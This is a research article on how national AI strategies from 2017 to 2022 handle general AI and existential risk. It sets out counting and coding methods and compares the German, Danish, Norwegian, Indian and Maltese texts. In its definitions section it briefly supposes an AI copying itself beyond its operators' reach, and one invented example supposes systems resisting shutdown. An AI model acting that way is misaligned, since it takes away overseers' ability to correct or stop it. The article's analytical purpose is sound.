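# Mentions of general AI and existential risk in national AI strategies, 2017–2022

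## What is a national AI strategy, and which countries published one between 2017 and 2022?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's coordinated aims and measures for artificial intelligence. Most histories start with Canada, which announced one in March 2017. By the end of 2022, governments had published about sixty. They deal mainly with research money, skills, data and industry. Some also mention general AI, meaning AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and the danger that people might lose control of such systems. Counting how many do so requires deciding which documents qualify as national strategies and then reading them.

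### Strategies and neighbouring documents

*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), an early survey for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), defined a strategy as a set of coordinated government policies with the clear aim of maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its harms to the economy and society. Dutton called "coordinated" the key word. The United States did not meet this definition because in 2018 it funded AI research and removed regulatory barriers without an overarching plan. Nigeria did not meet it either, because it had only announced a new agency for robotics and AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of a yearly survey from Stanford University, uses a looser definition that includes the United States. It counts any policy document that states the objective of supporting AI while maximizing its benefits for society.

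Many national AI strategies grew out of advisory reports, so the two are easy to confuse. The French prime minister asked the mathematician Cédric Villani in 2017 to examine AI policy, and Villani's report came out alongside the government's own strategy in March 2018. In Britain, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the former IBM vice president Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review in October 2017. Six months later, the government adopted many of its 18 recommendations in the AI Sector Deal. A warning in either report can be attributed to the government only if the government repeated it.

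A sector plan covers one industry or one branch of government, such as health or defence. A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a sector plan. The AI Sector Deal was part of a wider industrial strategy, but Dutton classed it as a comprehensive national strategy because it funded research, fellowships, science teaching and digital infrastructure and set up a centre for data ethics.

Laws also differ from strategies because they bind people, while a strategy states aims and sometimes commits money. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* counted 123 laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" in 31 of the 127 countries it checked, from 2016 to 2022. One of them, from Kyrgyzstan, sets the rules for a creative industries park. Some countries also have digital strategies in which AI is one subject among many. Both Dutton and the AI Index left out Brazil's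 E-Digital Strategy for that reason. Brazil published a separate AI strategy in 2021.

### The text of Canada's strategy

Canada's strategy began as a budget item. The University of Waterloo's *Canada funds $125 million pan-Canadian artificial intelligence strategy* (2017) carries the date 22 March 2017. In that year's budget the Government of Canada (2017) proposed 125 million Canadian dollars to launch a "Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy for research and talent". The relevant passage, headed "Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence", runs to five paragraphs:

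- examples of AI, such as phone applications that understand speech and self-driving cars, with its promise for the economy
- Canada's research lead, and the need to keep the activity in the country
- the money, and the three centres it would support, in Montréal, Toronto–Waterloo and Edmonton
- CIFAR's role as administrator of the funds
- a CIFAR programme that pioneered deep learning (a technique based on neural networks), with praise for two of its scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

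It contains nothing on general AI, long-term risk or loss of control.

Higher Education Strategy Associates wrote in its *2017 Budget Commentary* (2017) that the programme's stated mandate "retains some ambiguity". A week after the budget, Department of Finance Canada issued *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news release for the opening of the Vector Institute in Toronto, which added details about research chairs and graduate training but no new aims. Canada's entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reuses the budget's wording.

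CIFAR's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, as it stood in September 2018, gives a fuller early description of the strategy. It lists four goals: more researchers and graduates, three linked centres of excellence, "global thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, and a national research community. The third goal came with funding for working groups on AI and society, which could in principle have taken up long-term risk. One member of the strategy's international advisory committee, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk. But CIFAR's description does not mention existential risk.

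Canada's strategy is only five paragraphs in a budget document, so a cautious reader might not infer much from its not mentioning general AI or existential risk.

Other governments' documents are far longer. *Strategic AI Governance*, a 2024 comparison, lists 45 pages for Singapore's strategy of November 2019, 50 for the American research plan of June 2019 and 89 for Spain's strategy of November 2020. Canada's successor document, "AI for All", is also 50 pages long, according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

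Later summaries can mislead about what the 2017 text contained. Ethos' *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article from Singapore's civil service, credits "Canada's AI Strategy (2017)" with the ambition of advancing equity, diversity and inclusion. That ambition appears in neither the budget passage nor CIFAR's 2018 page. It may come from a later stage of the programme. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a page from Canada's industry ministry, describes a second phase that began in 2021 with 443.8 million dollars and new work on commercialization and standards. A search for a phrase in "the Canadian strategy" therefore needs to specify the text and its date.

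### The wave, year by year

Canada's national AI strategy is usually counted as the first, although the United States and South Korea both published related plans in 2016. The US plan is usually excluded because it dealt with research and development, but a 2023 study by J.P. Singh and Amarda Shehu for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, began its history of national strategies there. South Korea's master plan for an "intelligent information society" is usually excluded because it was preparation for a national AI strategy.

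The AI Index lists Canada, Japan, China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates as the five countries that published a national AI strategy in 2017. China's State Council set the most ambitious timetable. It wanted the country's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020, lead in fields such as drones and image recognition by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

In March 2018 President Macron announced a French strategy worth €1.5 billion. Britain, India, Mexico, Sweden, Taiwan and Germany also published strategies that year, and the European Commission issued a coordinated plan with the EU's member states, Norway and Switzerland. The AI Index lists 13 countries for 2019, more than for any other year. They include Russia, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Estonia, Malta and Qatar. The American entry was an executive order.

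*State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) lists Bulgaria, Egypt, Hungary, Latvia (in February), Poland and Spain as countries that published strategies in 2020. Indonesia also published a plan that year, running to 2045. By December 2020, the AI Index counted 32 countries with a strategy and 22 more developing one.

Brazil and Australia published national AI strategies in 2021, according to *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). Britain replaced its Sector Deal with a full National AI Strategy the same year. Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Turkey were still consulting on or drafting theirs that spring. The AI Index counted 62 strategies through the end of 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of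 AI Index*.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) draws on earlier research to divide these years into three waves. The strategies of 2017 prioritized scientific leadership and industrial competitiveness; those of 2018 to 2020 added ethics, the workforce and public services; and those from 2021 on gave more weight to managing risk. If that is right, passages about danger should be more common in the later documents. But "risk" can refer to a biased hiring program as easily as to a long-term danger.

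### What the documents contain, and who wrote them

Dutton sorted the contents of 18 strategies into eight areas: scientific research, AI talent, skills and the future of work, industrial use, ethical standards, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. Industrial use was the top priority in eight strategies and research in seven, while inclusion came last. Five strategies covered all eight areas, and seven covered four or fewer. The ethics area included councils and committees that would draft standards, and funding for research on explainable AI. None of the areas was long-term risk, so Dutton would have had to put any passage on it under another area or leave it out.

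This emphasis is not surprising given who wrote the strategies. In Germany the ministries of research, economic affairs and labour shared responsibility. Estonia gave the job to its economics ministry, South Korea to its science ministry, and India to NITI Aayog, a government policy institute. Other governments relied more on outsiders. A task force of experts developed Malta's strategy, and France consulted more than 400 experts. Chile went furthest in consulting the public. Galindo-Romero and colleagues report that it held 69 regional workshops and 15 webinars, and that over 7,000 people attended the webinars. A sentence about general AI could therefore have come from a minister's office or from a consulted scientist, and the finished text seldom makes clear which.

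### Why the number of strategies differs by source

The figures differ partly because of their dates, since a list from 2018 has to be shorter than one from 2022. They also measure different things.

| Source | Date of count | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutton | November 2018 | 18 | Governments with a funded strategy or a guiding document, including Canada |
| AI Index | December 2020 | 32 | Countries with a published strategy |
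| Galindo-Romero and colleagues | Early 2021 | Over 60 | Countries with strategies or other AI policy initiatives |
| Digital Watch | End of 2022 | 62 | National strategies since 2017 |
| Stimson Center | 2023 | Over 60 | Countries with national or sectoral AI policies since 2016 |
| Ethos | January 2025 | More than 60 | Countries with national strategies |

Dutton writes in the opening of the CIFAR report that 18 countries followed Canada, but the correct number is 17. The body of the report gives 17, or 18 including Canada, and all of Dutton's tallies use the total of 18.

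The figure "more than 60" needs care because it appears in sources from 2021, 2023 and 2025 and counts something different each time. Ethos took its number from the OECD's online database, where the 2021 figure covered countries with any AI policy initiative, such as a research grant scheme. That count can far exceed the number of national strategies. According to a document from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, in early 2024 the database held information on 70 jurisdictions but only a little over 50 national strategic and government-wide initiatives. Singh and Shehu wrote that over 60 countries had policies, but had 54 national plans to analyse.

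Sources also disagree about individual countries. Dutton counted Singapore and South Korea in 2018 because of their funding programmes, while the AI Index dates their strategies to 2019. Mexico was on both lists, but Galindo-Romero and colleagues placed it among the countries still developing a strategy in 2021. The disagreement is greatest for the United States, which has no strategy in Dutton's survey, an executive order in the AI Index, and a 50-page research plan in *Strategic AI Governance*. A search for mentions of general AI could give different results for each of those American documents. The AI Index's 62 is the best available total for the end of 2022, but it counts strategies, whereas the 2020 figure counted countries, so the two figures don't show a reliable trend.

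### General AI and related terms

Nearly all the AI that these governments wanted to promote was narrow AI, built for one task or a limited set of tasks. Speech recognition, which the Canadian budget mentions, is an example. General AI would be a single system that could do many kinds of work, such as drafting contracts and planning chemistry experiments, about as well as the people who do those jobs.

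Strategies use the term "strong AI" less consistently. Some use it as another name for general AI, while others use it to mean AI with a conscious mind. The difference matters because a machine might match people at every intellectual task without being conscious.

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intelligence, such as a system that outdoes the best human researchers in every science. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it beats people at only one game.

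An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples would be a pandemic that killed everyone and a permanent worldwide tyranny. Mass unemployment would not qualify if societies could recover from it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself to computers its operators cannot reach. Losing control of a system might do little damage, and AI could pose an existential risk without any loss of control, since people could deliberately use a system they control to build a catastrophic weapon. A government could therefore write about one of these dangers without having the other in mind.

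## What should count as a mention?

A mention is a passage in a national AI strategy that refers to general AI, superintelligence, long-term or existential risk from AI, or loss of control, whatever its wording. Mentions are difficult to count because no list of search terms covers every way of expressing these ideas. Two people who read the same strategy may reach different counts unless they agree beforehand on which documents to read, what to search for and how to classify what they find.

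### Which documents to read

A national AI strategy qualifies if a government published it between March 2017 and the end of 2022. Advisory reports, sector plans, laws and general digital strategies do not qualify. Annexes and footnotes count as part of the document, but titles in a reference list do not, because a strategy can cite a book about superintelligence without discussing the subject. Where a government replaced its strategy, as Britain did in 2021, each version is a separate document, so the readers should report separate totals for documents and countries.

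The choice of documents can bias a count of mentions. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, compared the strategies of six Gulf countries. They included only documents that dated from 2018 to 2024, were available in English or Arabic, and explicitly addressed AI governance. The governance condition suited their question, but a count of mentions that used it would exclude strategies that deal only with research funding and skills. Those strategies are probably less likely to mention general AI, so excluding them would raise the share that do.

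A strategy counts as silent only if someone has read its full text and found no mention. If nobody has read the full text, the strategy is unchecked. For example, if a researcher reads 25 of 60 strategies and finds mentions in five, the result is five out of 25, with 35 unchecked.

### Which words to search for

A word search finds likely passages quickly, and a reader then goes through the rest of the text for anything the search missed. The search should run on the original language. A starting list for five languages might look like this:

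| | English | French | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | artificial general intelligence, AGI, general AI, strong AI | IA générale, IA forte | allgemeine KI, starke KI | IA general, IA fuerte | 通用人工智能, 强人工智能 |
| Superintelligence | superintelligence | superintelligence | Superintelligenz | superinteligencia | 超级智能 |
| Existential risk | existential | risque existentiel | existenziell | riesgo existencial | 生存风险 |
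| Loss of control | loss of control, lose control | perte de contrôle | Kontrollverlust | pérdida de control | 失控 |

Search terms have to be adjusted for each language. German adjectives change their endings, so a search for "starke KI" misses "starken KI". In English, the letters "agi" occur inside "imaging" and "fragile", so the search for AGI has to match whole words in capitals. The usual Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and readers can tell which is meant only from the context. Albous and colleagues dealt with such problems by compiling a glossary of key AI terms in English and Arabic before analysing the texts.

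### Five classes of mention

The readers decide whether each passage they find refers to one of the subjects in the definition. If it does, they sort it into one or more of five classes. All the example sentences are invented.

| Class | What the passage must contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Defines general AI | An explanation of what the term means | "General AI would be able to learn any task that a person can learn." |
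| Calls it distant or out of scope | A statement that it is far off, or that the strategy does not deal with it | "Such systems are decades away, and we do not consider them further." |
| Makes it a research aim | A wish to build it or to work towards it | "Our new institute will pursue machines with general intelligence." |
| Names a danger | Something that could go wrong | "Future systems might prevent their operators from switching them off." |
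| Commits the government to act | A named public body and an action | "The ministry will test advanced systems each year for signs that they evade shutdown." |

Many passages will fall into several classes. Take another invented sentence: "General AI could do most jobs as well as a person, but it is decades away, and the ministry will fund research on keeping it under control." It defines general AI, calls it distant and commits the government to act. Research on control also suggests that something could go wrong, but the sentence does not state what. Two readers are more likely to agree if they go only by what a passage states, so this sentence stays out of the danger class.

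A government that promises 20 million euros to build general AI has stated both a research aim and a commitment. The total for commitments would therefore mix governments that want to build general AI with governments that want to guard against it, unless the readers record what each one promised. "Society should reflect on these questions" is not a commitment, because it names no public body and no action.

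A passage can be a mention without fitting any of the classes. For example, the readers count "General AI has long fascinated novelists" but assign it no class. A rule that a doctor must confirm every diagnosis a program makes is not a mention, because it requires human oversight of one system in use and does not raise the possibility of loss of control. A warning about what far more capable systems might do to society in later decades counts as long-term risk, but a forecast of job losses within ten years does not.

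A strategy with at least one mention counts once in the total, however many it contains. Measures based on word frequency are a poor substitute. Albous and colleagues used one that takes a word's share of all the words in a document, multiplies it by the number of documents in the collection, and divides the result by the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose a 20,000-word strategy uses "superintelligence" once and is the only one of six strategies to use it. The word scores 1/20,000 × 6, or 0.0003. If "data" occurs 300 times in the same strategy and appears in all six, it scores 0.015, fifty times as high. This measure is useful for learning what a strategy is mainly about, but it would give very little weight to a single warning.

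### False positives

A false positive is a passage that contains a search word but is about something else. Britain's 2021 strategy contains two. According to *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, the government described AI as a "general purpose technology", meaning one that, like electricity, has many possible applications and can transform the whole economy. The phrase refers to how widely people can use AI, and it would be just as true if every AI system were narrow. A search for "long-term" would also pick up the strategy's first pillar, on "the long-term needs of the AI ecosystem", which deals with skills, visas and research programmes.

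Other phrases contain a search term by accident. "We will build a strong AI ecosystem" (invented) includes "strong AI", and "general AI skills for civil servants" includes "general AI". "Going digital is an existential question for family firms" (also invented) is about bankruptcy. The problem is worse in German, because *Existenzgründung* is an ordinary word for starting a business and is likely to appear in any plan to support new companies. Searching for "existenzi" instead of "existenz" would exclude it.

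### Misses

It is better to search for too many terms than too few. A reader can dismiss a false positive in a few seconds. A missed mention does more harm, because the strategy then looks the same as one that contains no mention.

The most obvious reason a keyword search misses a mention is that the writer describes a danger without using any of the expected words. "We must make sure that machines cleverer than ourselves do not one day pursue aims of their own" (invented) contains no term from the English list, so only someone reading the full text would find it.

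Translation also causes searches to miss mentions. A translator might turn "starke KI" into "powerful AI", or 失控 into "disorder", and an English search would then find nothing. Albous and colleagues had their Arabic documents professionally translated and then translated back into Arabic. Comparing the two Arabic versions shows where the meaning has shifted. Doing this for dozens of strategies is expensive, but a researcher could do it for the most important passages.

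A scanned page is an image, so its words can't be searched until software converts them to text. Albous and colleagues needed such software for about 17% of their material, partly because some strategies had information boxes stored as images. They estimated its error rate at under 5%. The effect of a 5% error rate depends on whether it counts words or letters. If the software misreads one word in 20, it will get "superintelligence" right 95% of the time. If it misreads one letter in 20, with the errors spread at random, it will get all 17 letters right only about 42% of the time.

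### The American renaming of AI in 2026

A search term can also change meaning after a researcher has chosen it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the US government's name for all AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order takes its definition from an existing law on artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That would include a spam filter. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that elsewhere "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect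 beyond human abilities.

If a researcher searched American documents up to 2022 for "superintelligence", including the spelling with a space, and then ran the same search on documents from the end of 2026, almost every reference to AI of any kind in the later documents could register as a mention. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order's effects, records that on 2 October the government's AI website used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". If officials had only replaced one term with the other, the count would have risen from 0 to 45 in under four weeks, without any new sentences about machines that surpass people.

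Spelling doesn't reliably show which sense of the term a writer means. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes it as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. But the headline of Giella's own article uses one word for the government's version. Searching for "SI" is even less reliable, because "si" means "if" in French and Spanish. A researcher also can't change every "Super Intelligence" back to "AI", because some American writers still use the term in its older sense. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached or come close to real superintelligence.

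The strategies of 2017–2022 keep their original wording, because the order does not require agencies to rewrite earlier documents. Later descriptions of them may use different terms. Inside the Suits found that the White House's fact sheet on the order referred to the previous administration's "SI policies". Researchers should therefore search copies of the original documents and, in American texts written after the order, check what each use of the new term refers to. Its official meaning could change again, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026).

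### Measuring agreement between two readers

Even with a clear rule, some passages call for judgement, so two readers should work separately and compare their results before they discuss them. The simplest comparison is the percentage of strategies on which they agree, but this can be misleading if mentions are rare, because two careless readers who write "none" almost every time will agree on nearly every strategy.

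Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same number of "mention" and "none" answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two readers check 40 strategies for mentions. Both find a mention in six strategies, and neither finds one in 30. Each reader also finds a mention in two strategies where the other finds none. They agree on 36 of the 40, so observed agreement is 90%.

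Each reader found mentions in eight strategies, or 20%, and none in the other 80%. By chance, both would answer "mention" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "none" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Expected agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

Kappa falls further as mentions become rarer, even if the readers disagree no more often. In each of these invented cases there are 40 strategies, and each reader alone finds a mention in two:

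| Both find a mention | Both find none | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 30 | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 35 | 90% | 86% | 0.28 |
| 0 | 36 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

When mentions are common, the readers would agree about half the strategies by chance, which leaves 50 percentage points for improvement. Disagreeing about 10% of the strategies loses them 10 of those points. When both find a mention in only one strategy, they would agree about 86% by chance, so the same rate of disagreement loses them 10 of the remaining 14 points. This is a reasonable penalty if the aim is to find mentions, because the readers agreed about only one of the five strategies in which at least one of them found a mention.

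Rare mentions also make kappa unstable. In the case with six shared mentions, if one reader had noticed one of the passages that only the other had found, kappa would have risen from 0.69 to 0.78. Kappa is even less stable for the separate classes, since fewer strategies will name a danger than will mention general AI at all. Researchers should therefore publish the underlying counts with each kappa, along with the passages on which the readers disagreed.

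Kappa cannot detect a mistake that both readers make. If both rely on an English translation that leaves out a warning, they will agree that the strategy contains no warning, so at least one of them should read the original.

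## Which strategies named general AI only to define it or set it aside?

India, Germany, Denmark, Malta and Norway all mentioned general AI while explaining what AI is. Germany and Norway only defined it and remarked on scope or timing. India also listed general AI as a research topic, Denmark wanted influence over work on broader forms of AI, and Malta quoted a warning about human extinction to dismiss it. France's strategy has not been checked.

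### Leaving general AI out of the strategy

Germany set the clearest limit. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) dates from November of that year and has a definition box on pages 4 and 5, right after the foreword. The box sorts AI researchers into two groups. "Strong" AI means systems that "have the same intellectual capabilities as humans, or even exceed them", which takes in both general AI and superintelligence. "Weak" AI means solving specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government then chose the weak approach for its strategy and listed the five fields it had in mind:

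- logical deduction, for example to prove that a piece of software is correct
- software that models the knowledge of human experts
- finding patterns in data, including machine learning
- robots that control themselves
- interpreting speech, images and gestures

The government intended to spend about €3 billion on the strategy up to and including 2025 and to create at least 100 professorships, all for weak AI by its own definition. The limit was probably looser in practice than it looks, because the list includes machine learning, which people who hoped to build general AI in 2018 were mostly using too.

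In the box, the government didn't explain the choice, estimate when strong AI might arrive, or say whether it would be dangerous. In the foreword, on the same page, it wrote that future developments, "including opportunities and risks", should be anticipated as far as possible. It didn't connect this aim to strong AI, which would be an obvious candidate. It planned to develop the strategy further in early 2020.

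Denmark similarly based its strategy on AI as it stood in 2019. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Danish Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, describes AI in three stages (pp. 5–6). At the time, most systems did simple tasks in one area, such as recognizing images. In the "slightly longer term", the ministries expected AI to learn tasks in several areas, such as a household robot that learns to vacuum and tidy up without a separate program for each job. In the long term, AI that resembles human intelligence "could be developed", but they thought it impossible to know for certain "when – or whether at all" computers would reason at a human level. They aimed to get the most out of existing AI within "a foreseeable number of years" and added that later technology would call for measures they could not yet predict.

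The second stage got more attention than the third. The ministries noted that intense work on this "broader form" of AI was under way, and argued that Denmark had to strengthen its own AI development to influence the result. This comes close to making general AI a research aim, but a robot that can vacuum and tidy up falls far short of a machine that can do most intellectual work, so readers could reasonably disagree about how to class the passage. On page 9, the ministries also set a goal for Danish research to help shape AI "in the long term" according to Danish values, but this doesn't settle the question because they did not specify which kind of AI they meant.

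The Danish original, Finansministeriet og Erhvervsministeriet's *National strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), is worded a little more strongly than the English translation. The English describes AI that "resembles" human intelligence, while the Danish describes AI that "kan sidestilles med" (can be put on a par with) it. A system might resemble human intelligence in some ways and still be much weaker, so the Danish wording is closer to the definition of general AI. Next, the English refers to computers that reason at a human level, while the Danish refers to computer technology that reaches the same complexity as human intelligence. Neither version of the passage contains the term "general AI".

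The Danish government launched the strategy on 14 March 2019 with a press release from the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, *Denmark should be a frontrunner in responsible development and use* (2019). The press release warns that technologies like AI contain "hazardous elements" and expresses hope that the strategy will help Denmark handle AI's challenges "in the long run". It proposes building the technology on trust and transparency and keeping Danish scientists at the forefront. It does not link the hazards to human-level AI, and it is not part of the strategy itself.

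### Including general AI in the definition

Norway did the opposite of Germany. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (January 2020) has a short passage on page 10 headed "'Strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence". The ministry treated "strong AI" as another name for artificial general intelligence, without referring to consciousness. It wrote that "we are still a long way from" AI that resembles human intelligence, and that a narrow system can be very powerful at its own task.

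The ministry claimed that work on narrow AI in many separate areas does not "necessarily" bring general AI closer. It gave no argument, but one possible argument is that a program that plays chess and a program that finds tumours have little in common, and joining them gives a system that can do both tasks but is no better at learning a third. On the other hand, methods that researchers develop for one task often work for others. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared a few months after the strategy, was trained only to predict the next word of a text, yet it could translate, summarize and answer questions. GPT-3 shows that narrow training can produce unexpectedly broad abilities, but it doesn't refute the ministry's claim, because "necessarily" allows for exceptions.

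The passage ends: "Our definition embraces both 'strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence." The ministry had adapted the definition from a European Commission expert group. It covers systems that perceive their surroundings, process information and choose the best action to achieve a given goal. It doesn't limit how many kinds of goal a system can pursue, so it includes machines that nobody had built. It also covers some software that follows fixed rules ("if x happens, then do y"), such as programs that process benefit claims, depending on how complex the rules are.

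Read literally, the definition means the strategy's principles apply to general AI too. The government wanted AI in Norway to respect human rights and democracy and to have security built in, and it wanted supervisory authorities to check the systems in their areas. It set no end date for the strategy, so the principles would not lapse before general AI arrived, although the government expected to revise them. But the ministry didn't draw this conclusion, and none of the measures in the strategy's summary is aimed at general AI. The inclusion probably reflects the breadth of the definition more than any plan for such systems.

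### General AI as a research topic

India's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (NITI Aayog, June 2018) contains the fullest set of definitions, on page 15 at the end of a "technical primer".

The primer distinguishes weak from strong AI by whether the machine has a mind, and narrow from general AI by how many tasks it can do. Other governments treated these two distinctions as one. A chatbot with weak AI may hold a natural conversation with no sense of who it is, while strong AI would think "with a conscious, subjective mind". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, a narrow AI, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have won a game of tic-tac-toe, whereas general AI could complete "a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments".

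In the third definition, NITI Aayog combines them again. It says people often use "superintelligence" for "general and strong AI" that surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". This definition requires consciousness, so a machine that surpassed people but had no inner experience would not qualify, although it might be just as dangerous.

NITI Aayog wrote that nobody had yet claimed to have built general AI and that "the weight of expert opinion" put it "a long way off", without naming the experts. On page 22 it described AI as "still many years from achieving human like consciousness". It concluded that India should think of AI as an addition to an existing process, such as driving a car or sowing seeds, and not expect it to replace the whole process. This conclusion fits the document's focus on farming, health and education, but it has little to do with consciousness. AI was limited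 in 2018 because each system could do only the tasks it had been trained for.

India's strategy defined general AI and set it aside, but returned to it in the research chapter. There, NITI Aayog proposed a group of Centres of Research Excellence for basic research at India's leading science and technology institutes, each with funding of 500 million to one billion rupees. Page 56 lists "General AI" as one of seven possible focus areas, along with robotics, computer vision and AI that can explain its decisions.

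General AI appears again on page 62, in a proposal for a "CERN for AI", an international public laboratory modelled on the European centre for particle physics, which the psychologist Gary Marcus had proposed in 2017. NITI Aayog noted that current AI concentrated on narrow applications, and suggested that such a laboratory could advance the field "for the good of humanity". General AI comes first in its list of suggested research topics. On the next page, NITI Aayog credited OpenAI with making a start and described the company's mission as finding a path to "safe artificial general intelligence".

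So India wanted at least to consider building general AI, or helping to build it, though it is less clear how firmly. The document proposed research but did not commit India to it. NITI Aayog called it a discussion paper and deliberately left out the details of cost and execution. The centres could choose among the focus areas, so none would have had to work on general AI, and the document set no money aside for it.

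The word "safe" suggests that general AI could also be unsafe, but NITI Aayog did not explain how. The ethics chapter, on pages 85 to 89, covers biased data, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, privacy and legal liability, but never names general AI. Its model for safety is air travel, where investigators study each accident to prevent the next one. That works for accidents a society can survive and learn from, but it would not help with an existential risk, because there would be no later chance to apply the lessons. The chapter also proposes stopping lawsuits that rest only on "a fear of future damages", which is reasonable for a court but shows how firmly NITI Aayog had present-day products in mind.

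The one indirect link is NITI Aayog's suggestion that ethics councils at the research centres should set standards for their work "on the lines of OpenAI charter". That charter, which OpenAI had published two months earlier, is mainly about developing general AI safely and for everyone's benefit. It was a good model for the councils because the centres they would have overseen might choose general AI as a focus area. But NITI Aayog mentions the charter only in brackets, in a paragraph that begins with a British centre for data ethics, and may have chosen it only because it was new and well known.

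### Quoting a warning in order to dismiss it

Malta is the only one of the five to mention human extinction in its explanation of AI. On page 9 of *Malta: The Ultimate AI Launchpad* (2019), under the heading "How intelligent is AI?", the Malta.AI Taskforce quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The taskforce explained that "full" referred to general intelligence, the ability to learn something in one context and apply it in a quite different one.

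The taskforce then argued against giving the warning much weight:

1. Today's systems cannot apply what they learn beyond a specific task.
2. Engineers might build a system that can "in the distant future", but no existing system will turn into one by itself.
3. A future in which machines outthink people and threaten humanity is therefore "not a practical scenario", and is of little use to policymakers.
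4. The subject is suitable for academics, think tanks and Hollywood producers, but otherwise distracts from "the real and current risks of AI".

The third step does not follow from the second. Hawking warned about machines that people might develop, and the taskforce accepted that engineers might one day develop them, so it doesn't matter that existing systems won't become general by themselves. A distant danger can also be relevant to policy. Governments plan pensions decades ahead because preparation takes a long time. To judge whether general AI deserved similar attention in 2019, the taskforce needed to consider how likely the danger was, how bad it would be and how long preparation would take, but it considered only how far away the danger was.

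In the fourth step, the taskforce also switched from discussing machines that outthink people to "the rise of sentient AI". A machine would not need feelings to be difficult to stop, so doubts about sentience do not rebut Hawking.

The point about distraction is better. Officials have limited time, and page 10 lists problems that were already visible in 2019, including biased automated decisions, breaches of privacy, cyber threats and political manipulation. The taskforce also expected policymakers to deal with people who "corrupt or misapply" AI. Its main measures, an ethics framework and a voluntary certification scheme for AI systems, suited those problems. But a government could accept all of this and still ask one official to follow research on general AI, an option the taskforce didn't consider.

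If passages are classified only by what they state, Malta's belongs with Russia's and Britain's among those that describe a danger, because it clearly describes what could go wrong. But the Maltese taskforce's own opinion was nearly the opposite of Hawking's. A count of dangers should therefore also record whether the government accepted the danger, rejected it or only reported it. *Strategy and Vision for AI in Malta 2030*, a web page from Malta's digital innovation authority (MDIA), now presents a "realigned" strategy in place of the 2019 one.

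### France

France's strategy is harder to determine because President Macron announced it in a speech, at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018 (Cassard, *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). The Villani report is a poor substitute for the speech. HIIG's *Global AI race* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, notes a "striking" gap between the report's many proposals and Macron's few commitments.

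HIIG also reports that Macron saw a "Promethean promise" in AI that should not become a "dystopia". This dramatic language isn't enough for a mention, because "dystopia" could also describe a state that used narrow AI to watch all its citizens.

Official summaries of the French strategy don't refer to general AI. A parliamentary answer from the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, lists four aims: a stronger AI sector, open data, adapted rules and funding, and a definition of the ethical and political issues. The French Government's *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2021) describes the first phase as a programme that paid for research institutes, professorships, doctoral training and a supercomputer. The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation's press kit for the research strategy that followed in November 2018, *Stratégie nationale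 de recherche en IA* (2018), has headings on talent, the role of the state and ethics.

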